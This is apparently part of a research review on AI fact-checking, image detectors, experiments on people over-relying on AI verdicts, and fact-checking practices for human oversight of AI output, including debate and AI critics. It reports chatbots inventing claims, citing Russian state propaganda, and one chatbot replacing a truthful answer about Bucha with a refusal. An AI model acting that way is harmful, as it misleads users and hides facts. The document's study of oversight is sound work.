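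Chatbots have had trouble with both finding sources and judging them, which are separate skills. AFP cites an early 2025 Tow Center study of eight AI search tools, which found them "generally bad at declining to answer questions they couldn't answer accurately". In Full Fact's test, a Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks. The links worked, so a test that checked only for working links would have passed them.

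In October 2025 ISD, a disinformation research organisation, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on the war in Ukraine. Almost a fifth of their answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, and questions slanted in Russia's favour led to more such citations. An answer may cite state media to describe Russia's position without endorsing it, but a fact-checker would still want to know that the source belongs to one side in the war.

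ISD asked its questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and the language made little difference. Asking in Russian may make more. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, tested six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian with seven questions about established disinformation, including whether Ukraine had staged the massacre in Bucha. The four American chatbots answered 86–95% of the questions accurately and never endorsed propaganda, although they sometimes presented established facts as matters of opinion.

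DeepSeek, a Chinese model, answered accurately in English and Ukrainian but endorsed Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers (29%). Nilsson-Julien, in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, adds that another Russian answer (14%) was misleading. Even if the seven questions used in each language had been a random sample of possible questions, the true rate of endorsing Kremlin terms in Russian could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

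The results for Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, are much harder to attribute to chance. It endorsed propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English. Samokhodskyi also filmed it giving a truthful answer about Bucha, then replacing the answer with a refusal. He calls this deliberate censorship, although his method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, states that the research does not aim to prove intent. Regardless of who decided to use a filter, the recording is good evidence that a separate one blocked an answer the model could give.

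The Institute of the Estonian Language ran a much larger benchmark in June 2026, testing 60 models with 75 questions in three languages. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models came top, led by Claude Fable 5. Another Claude model scored the answers and may have favoured those that resembled its own. Disinformation experts validated its scoring, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The models couldn't search the web, so the benchmark doesn't show how they would handle propaganda sites in search results.

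### What detection tools measure

Detection tools are designed to establish only whether AI made something. An image detector is usually trained on many labelled examples to tell real pictures from generated ones. It picks up statistical patterns, many too fine for people to see, and produces a score that websites often show as a percentage. Text detectors commonly measure how predictable the words are, because language models favour likely words, so formulaic human writing can look machine-made. Video detectors often score individual frames, and sometimes the sound, and combine the results.

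Compression shrinks a file by discarding fine detail, where detectors find much of their evidence. It can erase traces of AI or leave patterns that resemble them. The chief executive of ZeroGPT, a detection company, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur and high contrast can cause false alarms, and that photographs from war zones often have several of these features.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested five AI image detectors in April and May 2026 (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). It started with 15 real images connected with the war in Iran and used AI to make two altered versions of each. One version had only better lighting and a blurred background, while the other changed the image's meaning, for example by adding a missile strike. NewsGuard counted any score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated".

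| Detector | Real images flagged | Lightly edited images flagged | Heavily altered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% | 15 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% | 14 of 15 |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% | 12 of 15 |

NewsGuard gives two conflicting figures for Hive's last result. With either figure, the two detectors that never flagged a real image missed more of the seriously altered images than the others did. AI or Not caught all 15 seriously altered images with only one false alarm, but it also flagged most of the images with harmless edits.

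Whether that last result is an error depends on what the user wants to know. A co-founder of ScamAI told NewsGuard that the company's tool treats any AI filter as manipulation. But a newspaper reader wants to know whether the missile hit the ship, and brighter lighting doesn't change that. During the war, Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumours of his death. Hive gave it a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, probably because a filter or light edit had blurred the background. People shared that score as proof that he was dead.

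Fifteen images per category is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of real photographs would still get all 15 right about one time in twenty, so the absence of false alarms from Hive and Sightengine doesn't prove that they are reliable on real photographs. Blachez and colleagues also used each tool's free or cheapest version and chose images from one war. They did not test text, video or pictures generated entirely by AI.

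### Reading a detector's score

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real items, and a newsroom runs it on 1,000 items, 50 of them fake. It catches 45 of the fakes but also flags 95 of the 950 real items, so only 45 of the 140 flagged items (32%) are fake.

As with the reference checkers, most of the alarms are false because fakes are rare. If half of the items were fake, 90% of the alarms would be correct. Fakes will be far rarer among pictures from a newspaper's own photographers than among anonymous posts about an air strike.

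An unflagged item in the same example has a 99.4% chance of being real, but it already had a 95% chance before the test. The 99.4% figure also assumes that forgers don't adapt, and anyone can run a fake through a public detector and keep altering it until it passes.

If two detectors made independent errors, a second alarm would raise the chance that an item is fake from 32% to 81%. But the same blur or compression can mislead both, so the real gain is smaller. The tools also often disagree. In NewsGuard's test, at least one differed from the others on 35 of the 45 images.

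That disagreement can help someone who wants to dismiss a genuine picture. ScamAI flagged six of NewsGuard's 15 real images, and the other tools added four more false alarms. A person who tried all five detectors could therefore have found an "AI-generated" verdict for six to ten of the 15 images and posted only that verdict. A fact-checker who sees a screenshot of a score should ask which other tools the person tried and whether they used the original file.

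Other evidence is usually more useful than another detection score. For example, comparisons with other pictures and videos from the same café confirmed that the Netanyahu video was authentic.

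## Experiments on people who check claims with and without AI

The help people get from a chatbot or detector depends partly on what they do with its answer. Experimenters can measure this by giving people claims that the experimenters have already checked. One study from before ChatGPT shows how professionals work without AI.

### Fact-checkers, historians and students

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) asked 45 people to think aloud as they evaluated live websites. Ten were professional fact-checkers, ten were historians with doctorates, and 25 were first-year students at Stanford. All of them could search the web and open other pages as they normally would.

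In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians would not choose between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College.

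Another task used minimumwage.com, a site that argues against raising wages. It belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit sponsor of nonpartisan research. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels runs both. Participants who had not found the institute after five minutes got a hint and up to three more minutes.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
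|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score on the wage site before any hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Traced the wage site to the firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time for those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The fact-checkers did better mainly because they left the page early. On average they spent 32 seconds on the College's page before going elsewhere, while nine of the students never left it. One fact-checker looked at the page for eight seconds, then searched for the organisation's name and read its Wikipedia entry. When he returned to the article, he recognised its advice that "no group should be singled out" as a reference to gay pupils, among others.

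Most of the historians stayed on the page and judged the article by its contents. Seven of the ten commented on its references, generally taking them as a sign of credibility. References were already weak evidence of credibility in 2017, and they are weaker now because a chatbot can add a list of them to any text.

Digital Promise, an education organisation, notes in its summary of the research that fact-checkers took longer than the others to look through search results before clicking on one. It also says they reached conclusions more slowly, but they were much faster on the two tasks above.

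The gap is large, but the tasks favoured people who look up a site's owner. Wineburg and McGrew chose sites whose backers were hard to identify from the page but easy to find elsewhere, and gave the most points for identifying them. They also compared occupations, so fact-checkers may have done better for reasons other than their method. Two historians left both sites within about half a minute, as the fact-checkers did, and quickly saw that the College was ideological, which is some evidence that the method matters. Another historian left the wage site but typed its name into the search engine with a space in it. Every result came from the organisation she was investigating, and she gave up.

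### Lateral reading when the source is a chatbot

Schools can teach lateral reading with some success. In a trial published in 2022, Wineburg and colleagues had teachers in an urban school district give six 50-minute lessons on it. Among 499 high-school students, those who had the lessons improved more at judging online sources than those in comparison classes. Many libraries and colleges teach a related routine called SIFT, which the educator Mike Caulfield devised. Its four steps are to stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotations and images to the original.

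SIFT's second step, investigating the source, mostly fails on a chatbot's answer. A student who investigates the chatbot that gave the answer about the levee will learn that it sometimes makes things up, but not which sentences in the answer are false. The student can still investigate any website the answer links to. The other steps still work. The student can look for local reporting on the council's meetings, then trace the mayor's remark to a recording and the engineering article to the journal's contents list.

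Checking a chatbot's answer takes the student longer than checking a website. A fact-checker who finds a public relations firm behind a website can distrust everything on it after three minutes' work. A chatbot's answer has no owner whose motives affect every sentence. The mayor's quotation may be false and the sentence next to it true, so the student has to check each claim separately.

Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it.

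In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) tested how people handle chatbot statements with no usable source. They gave 191 adults 12 statements, half of them true, through a chatbot running GPT-4o. Six statements had a link to a relevant page, and the other six had an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how critically they use AI, including how often they verify its output.

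When the chatbot gave no useful link, each extra point on the questionnaire was associated with a 10.3-percentage-point increase in accuracy. When it gave a relevant link, the increase was only 3.5 points and could be due to chance. This is consistent with the idea that people who habitually look elsewhere do better when the chatbot gives them nothing useful to open.

But the study is correlational, and its scoring rewarded guessing. An answer of "unsure" always counted as wrong, while a guess had an even chance of being right. People with high questionnaire scores chose "unsure" less often when there was no useful link, so part of their advantage may have come from a willingness to guess. Questionnaire scores also explained only 8% of the variation in accuracy on these statements. Testing the effect of lateral reading would require teaching it to some participants and not to others, then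 giving both groups chatbot answers to check.

### Help that is right and help that is wrong

Two studies published in 2024 found that AI help can make people worse at judging claims. DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with fact-checks from ChatGPT. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. People became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had mislabeled as false, and more likely to believe false ones when its fact-check was inconclusive.

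Si and colleagues had 80 paid online workers check claims with either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from a search system. The workers were similarly accurate with either kind of help, and faster with the explanations. However, they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong.

Newer experiments separate the two cases more carefully. In the most informative, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had crowdworkers rate the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. They also built an AI checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it up to 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

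The checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for a single unaided person. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Jain and colleagues therefore concentrated on those 280. They showed different parts of the checker's output to nine groups of about 72 people each, and none of it to a tenth group of about the same size.

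| What people saw | Their accuracy when the checker was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Clearly lower than with no help |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Seeing the AI checker's reasoning and verdict together helped people most when the checker was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain. This happened even though the interface displayed warnings in several places that the output could be misleading. Only quotations without a verdict clearly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%.

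The unaided figures are slightly inconsistent. If people scored 69.3% overall and 71.3% on the sentences the checker got right, they probably scored about 66% on the rest, not 61.5%, so quotations may have slightly lowered accuracy when the checker was wrong. With either figure, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Jain and colleagues then combined people with the checker. They accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise took a majority vote of people who had seen the quotations. This method was right 91.3% of the time, more often than the checker alone or the same method with unaided people (89.3%).

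These results depend on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that seeing a verdict raises people's accuracy by 15 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 20 when the AI is wrong. Verdicts would then improve accuracy overall if the AI were right more than 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would rise by 11.5 points. More accurate models therefore make verdicts more useful on average, even if people never learn to spot the errors. But if people accept every verdict, their judgments add nothing to the AI's.

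### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's answer when one's own check would have shown it was wrong. Researchers can't measure it without knowing how people would have done without help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right. On the 76 it got wrong, people adopted its answer more often than not, but their accuracy was still 5.3 points higher than without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of these people would presumably have got such hard questions wrong anyway, so counting how often they agreed with a wrong answer would exaggerate the harm.

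Most other studies lack this comparison. For example, in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a verdict from a mid-sized open model and two documents that participants could open on the same screen. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

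Participants could tell good verdicts from bad ones to some extent, but they still accepted over a third of the bad ones, even with the evidence one click away. The figures don't show how accurately they would have judged the claims themselves, since "do more research" is not a judgement that a claim is true or false. The AI was also designed to be wrong on half the claims, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. Users of a chatbot that is nearly always right may stop checking, as some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed had done.

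A third approach is to plant errors and test whether they affect people's work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot's replies while people worked on tasks with a search engine also available. They measured over-reliance by how much of the misinformation affected people's final work. This setup is closer to ordinary use than a series of true-or-false questions.

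### Checking with several tools

Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, let 22 people choose how to check an article about the film industry, as people outside a laboratory usually can. The participants had an automatic checker, an AI chat, a table of the data behind the article and a tool for drawing charts. Nine of them usually started with AI and then confirmed its answer by hand, six started by hand, and four did both at once. After running the automatic checker, participants often drew a chart to see whether its result was right.

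The researchers had written six claims into the article and knew the correct verdict for each. They could compare people with the automatic checker on 79 verdicts.

| Correct verdict | Automatic checker agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 (41%) | 15 of 29 (52%) |
| The data cannot settle it | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All | 71% | 76% |

The overall difference is four verdicts, too few to show that people with several tools do better than the checker alone. Both did badly on misleading claims. Most of the errors came from one claim, which correctly stated that dramas have the highest average rating but concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. A chart confirms the statistic, so drawing one could make a reader more confident in the wrong verdict. When participants misjudged a misleading claim, they usually called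 it true, and they rated their confidence in "true" verdicts at 6.6 out of 7.

Ten participants stopped checking once several tools agreed. Agreement between the automatic checker and the chat was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both ran on GPT-4.1. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the AI tools raised or lowered accuracy. The participants were also unusually well prepared, since all had university degrees and most used generative AI every day.

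### Designs meant to reduce over-reliance

The experiments best support showing people evidence without a verdict. Besides the DeepMind experiment, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for checking an AI's answers about a document: the full text, passages selected by a search tool, and an LLM's explanation of whether the text supported the answer. With the passages, people did about as well as with the full text and finished sooner. The explanation also saved time, but people trusted it too much and became less accurate. Long answers could make this worse.

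The passages therefore made checking faster without making it less accurate, which matters to people with too much to check. But if the search tool misses a paragraph that contradicts the answer, a person who reads only the selected passages will miss it too.

People also have to read the evidence. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies only 10–28% of people clicked on an AI's source links. In their own experiment, 64% opened both documents for every claim, probably in part because the documents were on the same screen. Explanations made people less likely to do this. Among those who saw no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 57% of those who saw the AI's verdict explained and 55% of those who saw its uncertainty explained.

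These explanations barely changed people's decisions. Participants found them more helpful than a bare verdict, but they accepted right and wrong verdicts about as often as people who had no explanation. Explaining the AI's uncertainty, which Warren and colleagues had expected to reduce over-reliance, did no better than justifying its verdict, and some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing. A newsroom that chose a tool by staff preference could easily pay for explanations that don't improve staff's judgement.

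Showing people only the AI's verdict worked surprisingly well in the DeepMind experiment. It helped when the verdict was right, and when the verdict was wrong, the fall in people's accuracy was not quite statistically significant. When a confidence score was added, the fall became significant. Jain and colleagues had told participants that the score was the likelihood that the verdict was correct, and it was fairly accurate. A score of 60% should have made people cautious, but the scores didn't protect them from wrong verdicts.

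Presenting arguments on both sides has a different weakness. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT explain why a claim might be true and why it might be false. People relied less on wrong explanations, but they did no better than with search passages alone. In the DeepMind experiment, the opposing outputs neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them. A person who sees two well-written cases and can't tell which is better has to rely on what they already thought. Researchers who study debate between AI systems usually give each side more than one turn.

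Jain and colleagues and Warren and colleagues both cite experiments in which people relied too heavily on AI less often if they had to give their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Those experiments involved other kinds of decisions, and neither team tested the method on fact-checking. The method addresses one likely cause of over-reliance, which is that accepting an answer takes less effort than checking it. But people must then judge every claim themselves, including the many that the AI would have got right. In an early version of Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants had unlimited time to decide whether claims were true, and they read the evidence and largely ignored the AI. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and changed the question so that people would pay attention to the AI.

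### Marking unsupported sentences

Software can also mark sentences that their cited sources do not support. Momeni and Hoeber (2026), in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring*, tried this with 36 computer science undergraduates who researched internet security in two sessions a week apart. Eighteen wrote their own notes. The other 18 got AI summaries and could run a checker that labelled each point as supported, partly supported, contradicted or missing evidence, and suggested corrections.

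Students accepted a correction in about 29% of the checks they ran in the first session and 36% in the second. These figures don't show how often students rejected corrections, because a check could find nothing wrong and Momeni and Hoeber do not report how many corrections the software offered. The increase could mean that students trusted the checker more, or that the summaries contained more errors in the second session.

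Accepting all of the checker's corrections would have been a mistake. Two networking experts reviewed 60 of its labels and found that about 91% of the "supported" labels were right, but only 68% of the "contradicted" labels and 63% of the "missing evidence" labels were. The checker also failed to flag 22% of the unsupported claims. These figures are rough because the experts reviewed only 15 labels of each kind, and they apply only to GPT-4o-mini. A missed error could be worse than having no checker, because a reader may assume that an unmarked sentence has passed the check.

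In a final writing task, the students with AI summaries covered more concepts accurately than the note-takers (10.6 on average against 8.1) but made fewer connections between them (2.7 against 4.5). They also gained less certainty about what they had learned. The study can't show whether the marks caused these differences, because the students who saw them also had summaries and editing tools that the note-takers lacked. A test of the marks would give two groups the same summaries and show the marks to only one.

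### Practised raters and professionals

The participants in these experiments on AI help were mostly crowdworkers and students, many of whom had little reason to care whether the claims were true. None of the experiments used a sample of professional fact-checkers, librarians or open-source investigators. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI explanations helped ordinary people spot untrustworthy news articles as accurately as professional journalists, although the explanations could also lead to over-reliance.

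The best clue about skilled users comes from a later round of the DeepMind experiment, in which Jain and colleagues brought back the same pool of crowdworkers after they had gained practice. Unaided, they now rated 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, though some of that gain may have come from weaker raters dropping out. On the sentences where the AI checker had low confidence, its quotations no longer helped them. Seeing its full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate than they were without help.

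Professional fact-checkers are even more practised, so they may gain less from AI help than most of these experiments suggest, and lose more when the AI starts with a verdict. Unlike the crowdworkers, they can phone a source, spend a day on one claim and ask a colleague to read the result. An experiment that gave them a few minutes and two documents would leave out much of what makes them good at the job.

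## What verification practice suggests for human oversight of AI output

Developers could build some of the checkers' working methods into the systems people use to supervise AI. The argument for this has five steps, some much better supported than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Some professionals already check claims from unreliable sources, mostly outside their own expertise. | Evidence: interviews, guidelines and reports from the job |
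| Their routines catch errors that people miss when they judge a text by how it looks. | Evidence, but mainly from experiments with ordinary websites |
| AI produces more output than people can read, and some of it is fluent and false. | Evidence: audits, newsroom trials and tests of chatbots |
| The routines would work on AI output for the same reasons that they work on human claims. | Analogy |
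| Oversight built on these routines would catch more errors than oversight without them. | Mostly analogy, with experiments on separate parts |

In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once, more than referees could read in any reasonable time (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*). Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human overseers long before any of it is too hard for experts to understand. If so, fact-checkers' experience is relevant, because NRK's 10,000 election videos were easy to understand but there were too many to watch.

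The weakest step is assuming that the routines would work on AI for the same reasons they work on people. A checker can often find a person's motive for lying, but a model's errors usually have none. The written routines may also leave out some of the checkers' skill. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from automated tools, reports that several struggled to explain how they reach a verdict and spoke of gut feeling or instinct. When pressed, they pointed to the evidence, which designers can at least use.

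Six practices are specific enough to copy: sorting claims by stakes, splitting a text into checkable claims, consulting a source the author does not control, allowing the verdict "could not be checked", recording steps so others can repeat them, and publishing corrections.

### Choosing claims and splitting them up

A hospital that uses AI to write patient leaflets could sort the claims in them by how much harm an error could do. A pharmacist would check every dose and every warning about side effects, while other staff would check a random sample of the rest. The tiered model that Bozkurt and colleagues proposed for community notes divides the work similarly.

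Jain and colleagues ran the closest test, although they sorted sentences by the AI checker's confidence instead of by how much harm an error could do. Having people rate only the sentences on which the checker was least confident raised overall accuracy. But about 125 of the roughly 167 remaining wrong ratings, calculated from the published percentages, were for sentences on which the checker was confident and which no person looked at. A high confidence score would therefore be a poor reason to leave a dose unchecked.

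Sorting by stakes requires someone to judge how much a claim matters before knowing whether it is wrong, and that judgement can be mistaken. Staff might treat a clinic's opening hours as trivial until an error sends a sick patient there when it is closed. The random sample gives them a chance to notice such misjudgements. Bodkin and colleagues likewise suggest that auditors of AI research pick some projects for their importance and others at random.

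The next practice, splitting, is useful because one false statement is easy to miss in a paragraph of true ones, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains. Automated fact-checking systems have worked this way for years. *FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, which used ChatGPT to extract claims from a text and turn each into a query. The system gathered evidence through web searches for facts, calculations for arithmetic, test runs for code and Google Scholar for references, then judged whether the evidence supported each claim. Developers generally intend such systems to support human decisions, according to *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024), a review of 199 papers.

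Models can split text into claims accurately. In a hand check of 410 extracted claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one that misstated the original and 13 that readers could not interpret without the surrounding text. Deciding how finely to split the text is harder. If a piece is too large, software may approve all of it after finding evidence for only part, an error that recurred in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). Very small pieces can also make fact-checking worse, as *CREDENCE* (2026) notes. The number of pieces also changes the score, according to *DecMetrics* (2025). A text with one false claim out of four scores 75% accurate, but splitting each of the three true claims in two raises the score to 86%.

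Splitting a text into claims can also lose the reasoning that connects them. In the film article that Thinh and colleagues used, the statistic about dramas was right but the conclusion drawn from it was wrong. A system could avoid this by listing the conclusion as a separate claim and checking whether the other claims support it.

### Outside sources and a third verdict

A librarian's best evidence comes from records the chatbot did not write, such as a journal's contents list. An oversight system could show the reviewer a claim with passages from outside sources, ask for a judgement, and only then reveal the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues found that quotations without a verdict helped people and did not clearly mislead them, which supports the first part of this design. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

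Outside sources may not help much if the reviewer has already seen the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers first read an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model that got 75% of the questions right, then researched online for about 20 minutes. They got 73–74% right, no better than the model. Their research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

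Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106, while two others scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer did harm, but the result is a good reason to test having people research first. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI's judgement in science, also starts by having people establish the answer independently.

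Some claims will remain unsettled after an honest search, so a reviewer needs a third verdict besides "supported" and "contradicted". An oversight system could send claims marked "could not be checked" to a specialist, or publish them with that label. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tries to trace each number in an AI-written research paper to the experiment that produced it. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%). But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and annotators judged that 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another were also traceable. Treating "not verified" as "false" would therefore have been wrong more often than right.

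The drawback is that about three-quarters of the claims still need a person to check them. If nobody has time, people may start treating "could not be checked" as "probably fine". The experiments also provide little evidence of how well people use this verdict, because Jain and colleagues and Lau and colleagues both scored uncertain answers as wrong.

### Records and corrections

Open-source investigators publish their steps so others can repeat them. A developer could similarly require an AI research agent to save the output of every run and link each number in its report to a specific file.

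It is essential to check that a number comes from the result it is said to describe. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people examine 256 numbers from 18 AI-written papers. About four-fifths of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. This error resembles a chimeric reference, which combines real details from different sources. Searching for the number anywhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. An LLM that checked the same evidence recognised more of the correct numbers than the researchers' software did, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

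A complete record can still describe a badly designed experiment, and it is useless if nobody reads it. Eigner and colleagues note that most people never open a model's written reasoning. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose that independent auditors also ask the staff responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research to explain it without AI help. If the staff couldn't, the research's release would stop.

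An organisation could keep a public log of confirmed errors, listing the cause of each and the other outputs that staff rechecked. If a leaflet contained a wrong dose, staff would look for the same mistake in every leaflet written with the same model and instructions. Eigner and colleagues' framework includes a log of every mismatch between a claim and what the software checked, and keeps old runs on record after someone restates a claim.

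Publishing corrections has the least evidence behind it, and nobody seems to have tested whether it makes people better at overseeing AI. The best example in its favour is İlter's withdrawn 17% figure, which was discredited because a reader could compare it with the published breakdown. However, an organisation that looks hard for errors will publish more corrections than one that doesn't look, so the length of a corrections log is a poor measure of the error rate.

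### Critics, debates and non-expert supervisors

AI safety researchers have mostly studied other forms of help for human judges. Bodkin and colleagues say there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production, so the evidence comes from experiments.

An AI critic points out possible errors in a piece of work, and a person decides whether each criticism is right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the papers' human reviewers and others from three AI models released in late 2025.

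| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

Each criticism addressed one aspect of a paper, so the method resembles splitting a text into claims. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms would waste a person's time, compared with nine in ten of the flags from İlter's first automatic pass over references. The limit of five criticisms per paper may have improved the models' results by keeping out weaker criticisms.

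About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made. The AI critics duplicated one another far more than the human reviewers did (21% against 3%), so a second or third AI critic adds less than it seems to. Together, the three models made fewer than half of the human reviewers' criticisms, so a person should not assume that work is sound because an AI critic found no fault with it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts that earlier AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes invented problems.

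In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a set of experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most non-experts know little about, and roughly half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for three turns of up to 100 words.

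People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below chance, however, because each question had two possible answers, so guessing alone would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 90 people, too few to rule out that 57.6% was also guesswork. Carro and colleagues found a larger gain when they combined several people's answers, weighting votes by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

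Debate resembles a fact-check that sets out the evidence on both sides, but the debates had no outside source because both debaters were copies of one model. The same experiments give some support for using the verdict "could not be checked". People were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, but 75.0% when they rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgements were that confident, and a system could have sent the rest for further checking.

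Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported an earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims, in which AI judges that imitated particular people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

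Researchers also run trials in which non-experts supervise a model with some form of help. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that they then measure how far the result falls short of expert supervision. Recchia and colleagues' web research experiment was a trial of this kind. It used answers that experts had verified, and it tested the practice of going to outside sources. In another experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an older model, about four hard questions each. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. Questioning the model is closer to asking a chatbot to confirm its own reference, which didn't work for Hjørland either. Showing people the model's arguments for both answers made them more accurate when its original answer was wrong, though not overall.

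In a more encouraging 2022 study, people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found that people did worse on factual questions if they talked to the model for more than one turn. People may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question they can.

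### What a random sample can show

Suppose a newspaper's AI writes 100,000 factual claims a month and its staff can check 300. They choose the 300 at random and find no errors. If 1% of all the claims were false, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make an error-free sample even less likely. The staff can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a random sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives this upper limit approximately.

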